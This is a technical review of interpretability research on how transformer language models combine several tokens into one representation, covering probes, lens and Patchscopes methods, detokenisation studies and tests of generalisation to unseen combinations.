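# How transformers represent concepts built from several tokens, and whether those representations extend to new combinations

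## Composite concepts, hidden states and the tools for reading them

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many of the concepts people write about are composite, meaning that they depend on several tokens together. For example, "gun" alone means a weapon, but "fake gun" means a toy or a replica. To handle the phrase correctly, a model must combine the two tokens somewhere between input and output. Researchers want to know where in the network this happens, what form the result takes, and whether that form extends to pairings absent from the training data.

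The problem of representing phrases predates transformers. Word2Vec, an influential method from 2013, gave every word one fixed vector regardless of context. Averaging the vectors of several words gives a vector for a phrase, but Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the average loses the phrase's structure. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Transformers instead compute a vector for each token that depends on its context.

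### One sentence through the network

Take "He dropped the fake gun", and suppose that each word is one token. The network starts by looking up a stored vector for each token. Apart from any mark of its position, the vector for "gun" is at this stage the one it would have in any other sentence. A stack of layers then changes it (GPT-3 has 96 of them), and each layer holds two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: at "gun" it can draw on the vectors for "He", "dropped", "the" and "fake" as well as on that of "gun" itself. The feed-forward block is a small network that works on each position separately, with no access to the others. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

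$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{\ell}$ the feed-forward output.

This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every block reads from and adds to. Whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block removes it. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one token position after one layer. It contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

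In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "fake" therefore contains no information from "gun", which comes later. A search for a representation of "fake gun" has to begin at "gun", the last token of the phrase, or at a later position that has copied information from it.

The hidden state at "gun" has another job as well, which is to predict the next token. After the last layer, $L$, the network normalises the vector (LN) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary entry:

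$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{L}))$$

Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. So a vector that may represent "fake gun" in a middle layer must encode a prediction of the next token, perhaps a full stop, by the last layer. A concept can therefore be easy to read in a middle layer but hard to read in the last, so researchers usually score every layer and plot the scores against depth, which gives a layer profile.

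### Five kinds of composite concept

Composite concepts fall into five kinds, according to what the separate tokens leave open.

- A word split into pieces. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and "autoregressive" is not among them. The model receives the word in fragments, the first of which is "aut".
- A phrase, such as "fake gun", in which one word changes what another contributes.
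- A pair of attributes, such as "red cube".
- A relation between two items, such as "John loves the girl".
- A two-step query, such as "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script".

Composite concepts differ in how far their parts determine the whole. "Aut" means nothing by itself, so a model can hardly work out "autoregressive" from its fragments and must have been trained on the word. By contrast, anyone who knows red things and cubes knows what a red cube is. One can arrange such pairs in a combination grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each object, and ask about any cell. Other phrases are less regular. "Fake" cancels part of the noun's meaning, and in an idiom like "kicked the bucket" the usual meanings of the words hardly help. In a relation, the same parts can form two different wholes, since the girl may love John or John the girl. The answer to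 a two-step query depends on something the text never mentions, such as Microsoft when the query asks who founded the company that makes Windows.

Asking whether a representation extends to new combinations therefore makes good sense for attributes, relations and two-step queries, and some sense for phrases. It makes little sense for most words split into several tokens, because there is no rule to extend.

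### Four tools for reading a hidden state

The oldest of the four tools is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the language model itself stays frozen:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i^{\ell} + b)$$

The input is one hidden state. The output $\hat{z}$ gives a probability for each label in a list the researcher chose beforehand, such as a list of colours. Training fits the weights $W$ and the bias $b$ to labelled examples. For a numerical property, a linear regression is used instead. The method assumes that the property corresponds to directions in the space of hidden states, so that a weighted sum can detect it.

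A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because it depends on the probe and its training data as much as on the model. Belinkov (2021) stresses this in *Probing Classifiers* and cites studies in which probes extracted significant information even from randomised networks. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in which the examples are given random labels, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Pimentel and colleagues objected that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state holds. That is true of the total, but a linear probe measures how much of that information the next block could extract with a single matrix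 multiplication, which is more useful for most questions about composite concepts.

The other three tools are decoding methods, which use parts of the model itself to turn a hidden state into words. The logit lens (2020) replaces $h^{L}$ in the formula for the next token with a hidden state from an intermediate layer, which amounts to skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training or labels, and it returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. But it assumes that intermediate layers use the same format as the last one, and often they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a sample text on which the logit lens gives nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

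Their own tool, the tuned lens, puts a learned translation in front:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell} h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

Each layer gets its own matrix $A_{\ell}$ and shift $b_{\ell}$. Belrose and colleagues train both on ordinary text to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. This method assumes only that one such linear map per layer is enough to bridge the difference in format, a weaker assumption than the logit lens's, and its forecasts are markedly better. Because the training target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, learning facts that the model lacks would not reduce the lens's training loss. But the lens can still learn, at layer 5, to use a cue that merely correlates with what layer 20 will compute, so an early correct forecast is weak evidence that the early layer computed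 the answer.

Both lenses are close to useless for phrases because they return only single tokens, as predictions of the next token. The phrase "fake gun" has no entry in the vocabulary and is not what comes next. The lenses do suit a two-step query whose hidden middle term is one token long.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) removes this limitation by using a model to generate free text from a hidden state. The method runs a model on a source prompt and saves one hidden state. It then runs a model on a different prompt, the target prompt, replaces the hidden state at a placeholder with the saved one, and continues the computation. A target prompt might list a few names with a short description of each and end in the placeholder "x", so that the model goes on to describe whatever the saved vector represents. The user chooses the target prompt, the position and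 layer at which to insert the vector, the model that runs the target prompt, and a mapping to apply to the vector before inserting it. The two lenses are special cases in which the vector goes straight into the last layer, unchanged for the logit lens and after a linear map for the tuned lens.

With "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the source text and the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna as both source and reader, the hidden state at the last token produced "Country in the United Kingdom" from layers 1 and 2, a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort from layer 4, and a correct description of Diana from layer 6. The vector seems to incorporate more of the name at later layers, but the reading model can also add its own knowledge in the layers after the insertion. A vector that encoded only "a famous Princess of Wales" might still produce a description of Diana. Ghandeharioun and colleagues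 accept that, in general, a success means the later computation can get the information from the vector, but does not guarantee that the vector stored all of it.

The Patchscopes paper also compares its method with linear probes on twelve tasks, such as naming a company's CEO from the hidden state of the company's name. Patchscopes did significantly better on six, and on the CEO task it scored 47.8% against the probe's 5.0%. The comparison favored Patchscopes, which was counted as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of target layer. Only one prediction from the probe was counted, and for half the tasks it was trained on fewer than 40 examples. The figures still show that a probe limited to a fixed list of labels works poorly when there are many possible answers and few examples.

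All four tools remain in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) covers them alongside the Jacobian lens (a newer relative of the other lenses) and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe hidden states in words.

### Systematicity, from 1988 to SCAN

The idea of testing a network on new combinations comes from an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, since one can learn any page without the rest. They explained systematicity by saying that speakers build sentences from parts, each of which means roughly the same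 thing wherever it occurs. They argued that thought is systematic too, so mental representations must also have parts that recur. In their view, the neural networks of the time had no such parts, so the mind could not be a network of that kind.

A footnote in their paper bears directly on hidden states. A vector with one feature for John-as-lover and another, unrelated feature for John-as-loved can represent both sentences. But having the first feature doesn't require the network to have the second, so the speaker's systematicity remains unexplained. A probe for John-as-lover would still score highly on such a network.

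Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument experimentally. Their SCAN task consists of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps of walking. They trained recurrent networks, the sequence models that transformers have since replaced, and tested them on commands left out of training. The best result was 99.8% correct when the left-out commands were chosen at random, but 20.8% when they required longer action sequences than any in training. In the test closest to the 1988 argument, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network got 1.2% right on commands such as "jump twice".

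The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Turning left also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, so the network had already been trained on that action in context. Adding a few combined "jump" commands to the training data also raised accuracy, to 38.3% with eight commands and 88.4% with 32. These networks did generalise, but gradually and from many examples, whereas a network that had learned the rule would have needed only one.

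Researchers now use "compositional generalisation" to mean handling held-out combinations correctly. These combinations are missing from training, though each of their parts appears there in other combinations. The difficulty of a test depends on which combinations it holds out. The philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished weak systematicity, where every word has already appeared in the same grammatical position in training, from strong systematicity, where the model must handle a word in a position where it hasn't appeared. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) place the random split of the SCAN benchmark at the weak level and see its "jump" split as aimed at the strong one.

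### Behaviour, representation and three separate questions

SCAN scores a model's outputs, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about its internal representations. Vegner and colleagues call these behavioural and representational systematicity, and criticise much of the literature for conflating them. Either can be a misleading guide to the other. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that a network can do well on SCAN without generalising in any strong sense. Conversely, a model that seemed to fail a test can do better when the answers are written differently. In COGS, models translate English sentences into logical forms. Its successor, ReCOGS, rewrote those logical forms without altering their meaning, and scores on new sentence structures rose sharply.

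Lake and Baroni briefly examined the inside of their networks by measuring the cosine between the vectors of different commands, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73. The nearest neighbour of "jump", which was trained in isolation, was at only 0.15. The network had no link between "jump" and the other verbs that would have let it apply their rules to "jump".

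A claim that a transformer represents a composite concept needs separate evidence on three points: whether the concept can be read from the hidden states, whether the read-out still works on combinations absent from the read-out's training data, and whether the model itself uses the information the read-out finds.

A high probe score shows only that the probe can read the concept from the hidden state. A low score is even less conclusive, because the concept may be represented at another token position or in a form that no linear probe can detect.

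A read-out that works on familiar data can fail on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe for harmful requests on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it that scored 99.6% on data like its training set and 29.5% on a different collection of harmful requests. The second test changed topic, wording and style all at once, so the drop does not show which of them the probe had relied on. To isolate the effect of a new combination, a test must keep every part familiar.

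Showing that the model uses the information is the hardest of the three, because a probe can decode information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet their probes could still decode it from the hidden states. Kobayashi and colleagues found a clearer case, which Vegner and colleagues describe. They trained a transformer on problems that each combined several hidden variables, and could decode those variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new combinations. It succeeded only when the researchers attached a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

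## Where the pieces of a word become one representation

All of these tests start from a hidden state, which the researcher must first choose. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model has 640 hidden states, and most contain no trace of any given composite concept. Words split into several tokens are the easiest case for learning how to choose, because we know what the pieces should form. For example, "un", "h" and "appiness" form "unhappiness". Researchers call the joining of the pieces detokenisation.

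As with "fake gun", the pieces are combined at the last one, seemingly in two steps. In the early layers, attention at "appiness" brings in information about "un" and "h". The feed-forward block then combines this with what the position already holds, mainly the stored vector for "appiness" (its embedding), and adds the result to the residual stream. After a few layers, the hidden state at "appiness" represents the whole word.

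### Recovering a whole word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether hidden states differ between real words and non-words. They took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, splits into two to four tokens. To make non-words, they shuffled these tokens between words but kept each in its usual position, so that "ing" still came last. They then classified the hidden state at the last token by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the first layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

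At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy was 61%, 28 points lower than at the last token. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects complete words, not just tokens that often occur together. The comparison is not quite fair, because the last token of a three-piece word has two earlier pieces as context and the middle token has only one, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

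They next tried to recover the word itself. They took words that the tokeniser keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They ran each split word with the 100 tokens that came before it in the original text, then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This is the logit lens with input embeddings in place of the unembedding matrix, because the aim was to find the current word, not the next one. The test succeeded if the closest embedding was that of the original word. The success rate peaked at over 80% at layer 15 and then fell, possibly because later layers shift towards predicting the next token. For 93.2% of the words, the test succeeded at one or more layers. Typos such as "develoment" also break a word into unfamiliar pieces, and for these the best layer recovered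 the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

These splits are artificial. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that models can handle such splits in their input but very rarely produce them. Words that the tokeniser always splits are a harder test, because they have no embedding of their own to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words with Patchscopes, inserting the last piece's hidden state into a prompt designed to make the model repeat the word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B repeated the word correctly in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state led to a correct repetition.

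The peak may come earlier, at layers 5 to 7 instead of 15, because the methods differ rather than because naturally split words come together sooner. Patchscopes sends the vector through the whole model again, which may complete a partly formed representation, whereas the comparison with embeddings requires the vector to match the word's embedding already. When Patchscopes fails to recover a word, the model may have no single representation of it, or the method may have failed to extract one. When Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to find new vocabulary entries, it recovered 72.9% of the split words they tried from English Wikipedia but only 16.0% of those from Arabic Wikipedia.

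Models seem to assemble long words in stages. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to parts of words as well as whole words in 14 languages. In their example, the tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They could decode "Lay" from the middle token at the first layer and "Layla" from the last token at the fifth. A middle token may therefore contain a usable representation of part of the word, but not of the whole word.

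### What the last piece loses

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, each of the three before it and the one after from a single hidden state. On most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after several layers. On the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for both dropped sharply in the early layers. The same drop appeared on the last tokens of words split into several tokens, but it was much weaker on first and middle tokens. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking that the hidden state at "Wars" might store a record of "Star".

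Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and take it as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a single unit. The term is a little strong, because Llama2-7B can repeat many split words in full from the last piece's hidden state at layers 5 to 7. For those words, that state must still contain enough information to identify the pieces. The change is that a linear probe trained on ordinary text becomes less able to find a separate record of each token.

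They then turned the effect into a method for listing a model's implicit vocabulary, meaning the multi-token units that it treats as single items. Each sequence of $n$ tokens gets an erasure score $\psi$, based on how far the probability that the probes assign to the correct token falls between layers 1 and 9:

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

Here $D_{\text{last}}$ is the fall for the probe that names the last token from its own hidden state. At each token of the sequence, other probes name the two tokens before that token. $D_{\text{in}}$ sums the falls for named tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ sums the falls for those outside it. A sequence therefore scores highly when the probes become worse at naming its own tokens but can still name the tokens before it. The $D_{\text{out}}$ penalty stops the method from picking out "gary" when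 the real unit is "Calgary". An algorithm scores every possible sequence in a document, then keeps sequences in descending order of score, skipping any that overlap with one already kept.

On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 900 for Llama-3-8b. The Llama-2 list includes "Mediterranean", "North Dakota" and "intermittently", and 44.9% of its entries are multi-token words or named entities. Only 5% of the Llama-3 entries are, and the top-scoring sequence in one document was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3, whose token vocabulary is four times larger, has larger units. They may be right, but there is no list of the model's true units to check against, and noise would look similar. The method is useful for finding examples of joined units, but the Llama-2 list contains under 2%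 of the multi-token words in the articles, so a word's absence from it means very little.

### Separating the work of attention from that of the feed-forward block

Kaplan and colleagues found some evidence for the two steps. In layers 1 and 2, the second token of naturally split two-token words attended to the first more strongly than whole words attend to the token before them. In layers 3 to 17, it attended less strongly. They also looked for feed-forward outputs that decode to the whole word. For artificially split words, such as "eating" split into "eat" and "ing", these outputs occurred in about 5% of layers, and deleting them reduced the recovery rate from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of feed-forward outputs at random had almost no effect.

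The deletions also made the model's answers less accurate. When asked for the capital of a country whose name had been artificially split, Llama2-7B was right 88% of the time. Random deletions lowered this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that decoded to the country's name lowered it to 41%.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, designed an experiment to separate the two steps more cleanly. They used only words that the tokeniser can represent as one token, and ran each word both whole and artificially split. The hidden state of the whole word then serves as the target. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine between the two states at the last token in the second-to-last layer:

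$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h^{\,n-2}_{\text{split}},\; h^{\,n-2}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of layers, counted from zero. Canonicity tracks what the model does next. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the top prediction for the next token matched that of the whole word 78% of the time. In the lowest fifth it matched 24% of the time. "Advanced" works when split as "ad" and "vanced", but after "advance" and "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

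Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece. "Po|or" succeeds (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" fails (0.48). Both end in the same piece, so the difference must reach the last position through attention. "Fo|lder" and "fo|od" share their first piece, so attention brings in nearly the same information, and the difference must come from how the network combines that information with the local embedding.

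For about 6,000 pairs of each type, they used activation patching, copying one block's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed run. They then let the failed run finish and measured how far its final state had moved towards the successful word. In pairs that share the last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single block. In pairs that share the first piece, copying that attention output closed only 1%, while copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53%. This is good evidence that the two blocks have different functions. The effect also seems largely specific to split words. Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

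Attention adds only a weak signal of the whole word. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and most of the effect came from three of them. The mean cosine between these heads' outputs and the whole word's embedding was 0.053. The feed-forward block has to build the word's representation from this signal and the local embedding, and removing its output at layer 1 lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78.

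Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward block as retrieving the word from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter concluded that the block does not look words up one by one, because canonicity changed smoothly when they multiplied the block's output by factors from 0 to 4. But scaling the output would have a gradual effect even if the block had produced it by lookup, so the question remains open.

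A larger gap, which they acknowledge, is that the design works only for words that have a single-token form. Rare words, technical terms and many proper names don't have one, though detokenisation arguably matters most for them. For words that are always split, the evidence is Kaplan and colleagues' Patchscopes results and attention measurements, plus the erasure effect. None of these studies shows by intervention that the same two steps apply to these words.

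### How deep the joining goes

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on twelve models from eight families and found both steps in every one. To measure depth, they copied the whole hidden state at the last piece from the successful run, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. The table gives this layer for seven of the models, with layers numbered from zero.

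| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT2-XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The models differ in how they encode token positions. RoPE and ALiBi make the distance between two tokens directly available to attention. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate vector for each absolute position, and attention has to compute from these vectors which tokens are adjacent. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this is why the older models need more layers, though they have not tested the explanation. Size does not seem to be the reason, since OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B are about equally large.

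Words with more pieces take more layers to combine, but not proportionally more. Llama2-7B has already combined a six-piece word by layer 6. Each middle piece picks up information about the first piece within a window of two or three layers and makes it available to later positions.

These layers are much earlier than the layer-15 peak that Kaplan and colleagues found in the same model, because the two tests measure different things. Patching finds the layer where the last piece contains enough information for the rest of the network to finish the word, while the comparison with embeddings finds the layer where the hidden state most resembles the word's stored vector.

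A model may use a word before the layers where that word is easiest to decode. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters and decoded the hidden states at each layer. Gemma-2-9B recovered most of the words in its early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered only about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. Yet removing that early quarter made Llama's answers much less accurate, while removing the words after the later rise in recovery made little difference.

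### Evidence from the weights alone

All of these experiments depend on the words the researchers chose. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided this by studying the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model. The attention score between two tokens determines how much information passes from one to the other. In that layer it depends only on the two tokens and their positions, so they could split it algebraically into six terms. One of them contains only the two token embeddings:

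$$T^{ee}_{i,j} = \frac{e_i\, W^{QK} e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W^{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to one attention head, and the $\sigma$ terms come from normalisation. This term measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, wherever the two stand. For the current token "iens", the highest score in head 7 belongs to "sap" and the second highest to "Al", which give "sapiens" and "Aliens".

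To test whether this holds in general, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in web text. Head 7 ranked the common pairs above the others with an average AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other heads did worse than chance, including head 1, which favours tokens identical to the current one. Two further terms depend only on position and together favour nearby tokens. So the weights already direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

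They suggest that the first layer of this GPT-2 may contain the main mechanism, because the model has only 12 layers. Results from larger GPT-2 models make that doubtful, since those models need about seven layers even for two-piece words. The analysis also covers only where attention goes, not what the feed-forward block does with the information, and it does not explain how a model avoids joining a whole word to its neighbour.

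### Three patterns across model families

If a word's vector were simply the sum of its pieces' vectors, one could compute it without running the word at all. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested this on six models from five families, using 3,432 English words that have both a single-token form and a two-piece split in every model's vocabulary. They ran each piece on its own, added the two hidden states, and learned a rotation that maps these sums onto the hidden states of the whole words. On words not used to fit the rotation, they counted how often the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in every model, but how well it worked followed three patterns:

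- In Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, the match was high and stayed high through the later layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it was good in the early layers and dropped in the later ones.
- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was moderate at the embedding layer and collapsed almost immediately afterwards.

The versions of these models without instruction tuning showed the same patterns, so the differences arise in pretraining. Peng and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, but the developers have not disclosed enough about it to check.

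They interpret the patterns as three strategies for composing words. However, the models processed the pieces separately, so no attention passed between the pieces and the models could not compose them. The results show only how closely a sum of separate vectors resembles the whole word's vector. When the pieces ran together, the sum matched the whole word's vector well in the middle layers of the Llama models. But that sum includes the hidden state of the last piece, which may already represent the whole word, so the high score does not show that the models compose words by addition.

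Even when the sum was a poor match, it retained some information about the word. In all six models, a linear classifier could use the sum to distinguish root words like "dog" from words with parts like "prepared", with an F1 score above 80%, compared with 56% for a random baseline. Word length was easiest to recover from the early layers, harder from the middle ones and somewhat easier again from the last ones. The best layer therefore depends on the property, even for a single word.

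### Choosing the position and layer

In a model where each token attends only to earlier ones, a word's representation should be read at its last token, because only that token can draw on all the others in the word. This is now a common choice, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), for example, reads grammatical features there. Finding the last token means tokenising the full sentence exactly as the model will receive it, because small changes can move the token boundaries. Llama-2-7b, for instance, splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

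The depths in the table are a sensible starting point for choosing a layer. In a RoPE model, this is about layer 5 or 6 for words of up to four pieces, while in an older model with learned positions it can be layer 17. Scoring every layer on words kept out of the final test then identifies the best one. In Llama2-7B, the usable range extends to about layer 20, after which the word becomes harder to read. A decoding method and a probe may work best at different layers, as the peaks at layers 5 to 7 and at layer 15 show, so each needs its own layer-by-layer scores.

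The second-to-last piece is also a useful control. If it scores as well as the last piece, the read-out is probably detecting a fragment rather than the whole word.

In models whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens, the first piece is the worst place to read a word's representation. Given the same preceding text, "un" has exactly the same hidden state at every layer whether "happiness" or "able" follows. A probe on that state can only guess the word from its beginning, so it will do well on words with a distinctive first piece and fail on words that share one. This limit does not apply to models such as XLM-RoBERTa, in which tokens attend in both directions, and *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) includes the first piece among the options it compares for such models.

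Averaging over the pieces is less harmful, but it mixes the representation of the finished word with those of fragments. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes for grammatical features of words scored 82.57% on the last token and 75.28% on the average in the multilingual model mT5. The gap was similar in ByT5, which processes text byte by byte. An average also preserves the identity of pieces such as "ing", so a probe may score well using spelling alone.

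If a word's representation is read at too early a layer, accuracy should fall as the number of pieces grows, since longer words take more layers to join. If it is read at too late a layer, decoding methods start to return likely next words. A read-out fitted at one position also may not work at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token of a text, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. The results were worse in every case than those from the last token alone.

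## Building a test on combinations the probe has not seen

How to interpret the score of a probe trained at the chosen token position depends on which examples it was trained on. Researchers usually split the sentences at random, so for a composite concept, nearly every combination in the test set also appears in the training set.

### A grid of ten colours and ten objects

Suppose we want to test whether the hidden state at "cube" in "She put the red cube on the shelf" contains the colour. Ten colours and ten objects form a grid of 100 cells, one for each pair. Putting every pair into the same 20 sentence frames gives 2,000 sentences and ensures that the frame doesn't indicate the colour. The probe receives the hidden state at the object's last token and chooses among the ten colours.

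A random 80/20 split puts 1,600 sentences in training and 400 in the test. A pair is missing from training only if all 20 of its sentences land in the test set, and the chance of that for any given pair is below one in ten trillion. So a probe that memorised the label for each of the 100 pairs, without learning anything general about red, would score 100%. A linear probe can come close to doing this, because on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers it has more than enough weights to give 100 distinct pairs any labels.

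The solution is to hold out whole cells. Keeping 20 cells out of training, two for each colour and two for each object, still gives 1,600 training examples and 400 test examples. Each colour still appears in training with eight objects, and each object with eight colours. The table has no entries for the held-out pairs, so its accuracy falls to chance, which is 10%. A probe that had learned which colours go with which objects would score 0%, because it would always label a cube with one of the eight colours paired with cubes in training, and the right answer is always one of the other two. A score well above 10% means that some of the information the probe uses to identify red in eight objects is also present in the two new ones.

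One way to choose the test cells is to number the colours and the objects from 0 to 9 and hold out every cell where the object's number equals the colour's or is one higher (with 0 following 9). Shifting this pattern by two gives the next set, and five such sets cover the grid. Each set contains only 20 new combinations, however many sentences they appear in, so error bars should come from resampling whole cells.

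These combinations are new only to the probe, since the language model's training data surely mentions red cubes. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the model represents red similarly when it describes different objects, but not that the model could handle a pairing absent from its training data.

### Five kinds of split

Holding out cells is one of five common ways to divide the data, and they support different conclusions.

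| Split | What the test set contains | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen sentences | Familiar pairs in new sentences | The property is readable for these pairs |
| Unseen combinations | New pairs of familiar values | The read-out works across partners |
| Unseen values | A word absent from training, such as an eleventh object | The read-out does not rely on having stored that word |
| Whole condition left out | A construction, topic or data source absent from training | The read-out survives several changes at once |
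| Greater depth | Phrases with more parts, such as "small red cube" | The read-out does not depend on how many parts the phrase has |

A study can have a good grid and still test probes only on new sentences, not new combinations. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests to an AI assistant by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change something, such as by booking a flight. These three yes-or-no attributes give eight cells. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three attributes right for 94.0% of the test requests, many of which came from new domains. But the training data included all eight cells, so, as Choo and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show whether the probes would work on an unseen cell. They could have tested this by training on seven cells and testing on the eighth,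 because the training data would still have included both values of every attribute.

For unseen combinations, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a formal definition. With $k$ concepts, the grid is

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathcal{C}_1 \times \mathcal{C}_2 \times \cdots \times \mathcal{C}_k$$

and the training support $T$ is the set of cells that training may contain. Their condition, transferability, requires a read-out trained on any permitted $T$ to classify every cell of $\mathcal{C}$ correctly. The word "any" matters in practice, because a probe may pass on one choice of held-out cells and fail on another. This is a reason to run all five sets of the colour grid and not just the first. Earlier vision studies permitted quite different supports. One drew 70% of all combinations at random,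 for instance, while another required only that every value appear somewhere. Their scores are hard to compare, since the difficulty depends on how much of the grid training covers.

A probe with ten colour labels cannot predict an eleventh colour, so a test of a colour probe can leave out whole objects but not whole colours. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, left out objects when predicting how likely people think it is to find an object in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. The study put all pairs with the same object in the same fold (one of the parts into which cross-validation divides the data).

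Nonsense words make a stricter test, because they are almost certainly new to the language model as well as to the probe. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that predicts the direction of cause and effect. After training on questions about real things, the probe was right 84.4% and 91.3% of the time on two sets of questions about made-up things, where chance is 50%.

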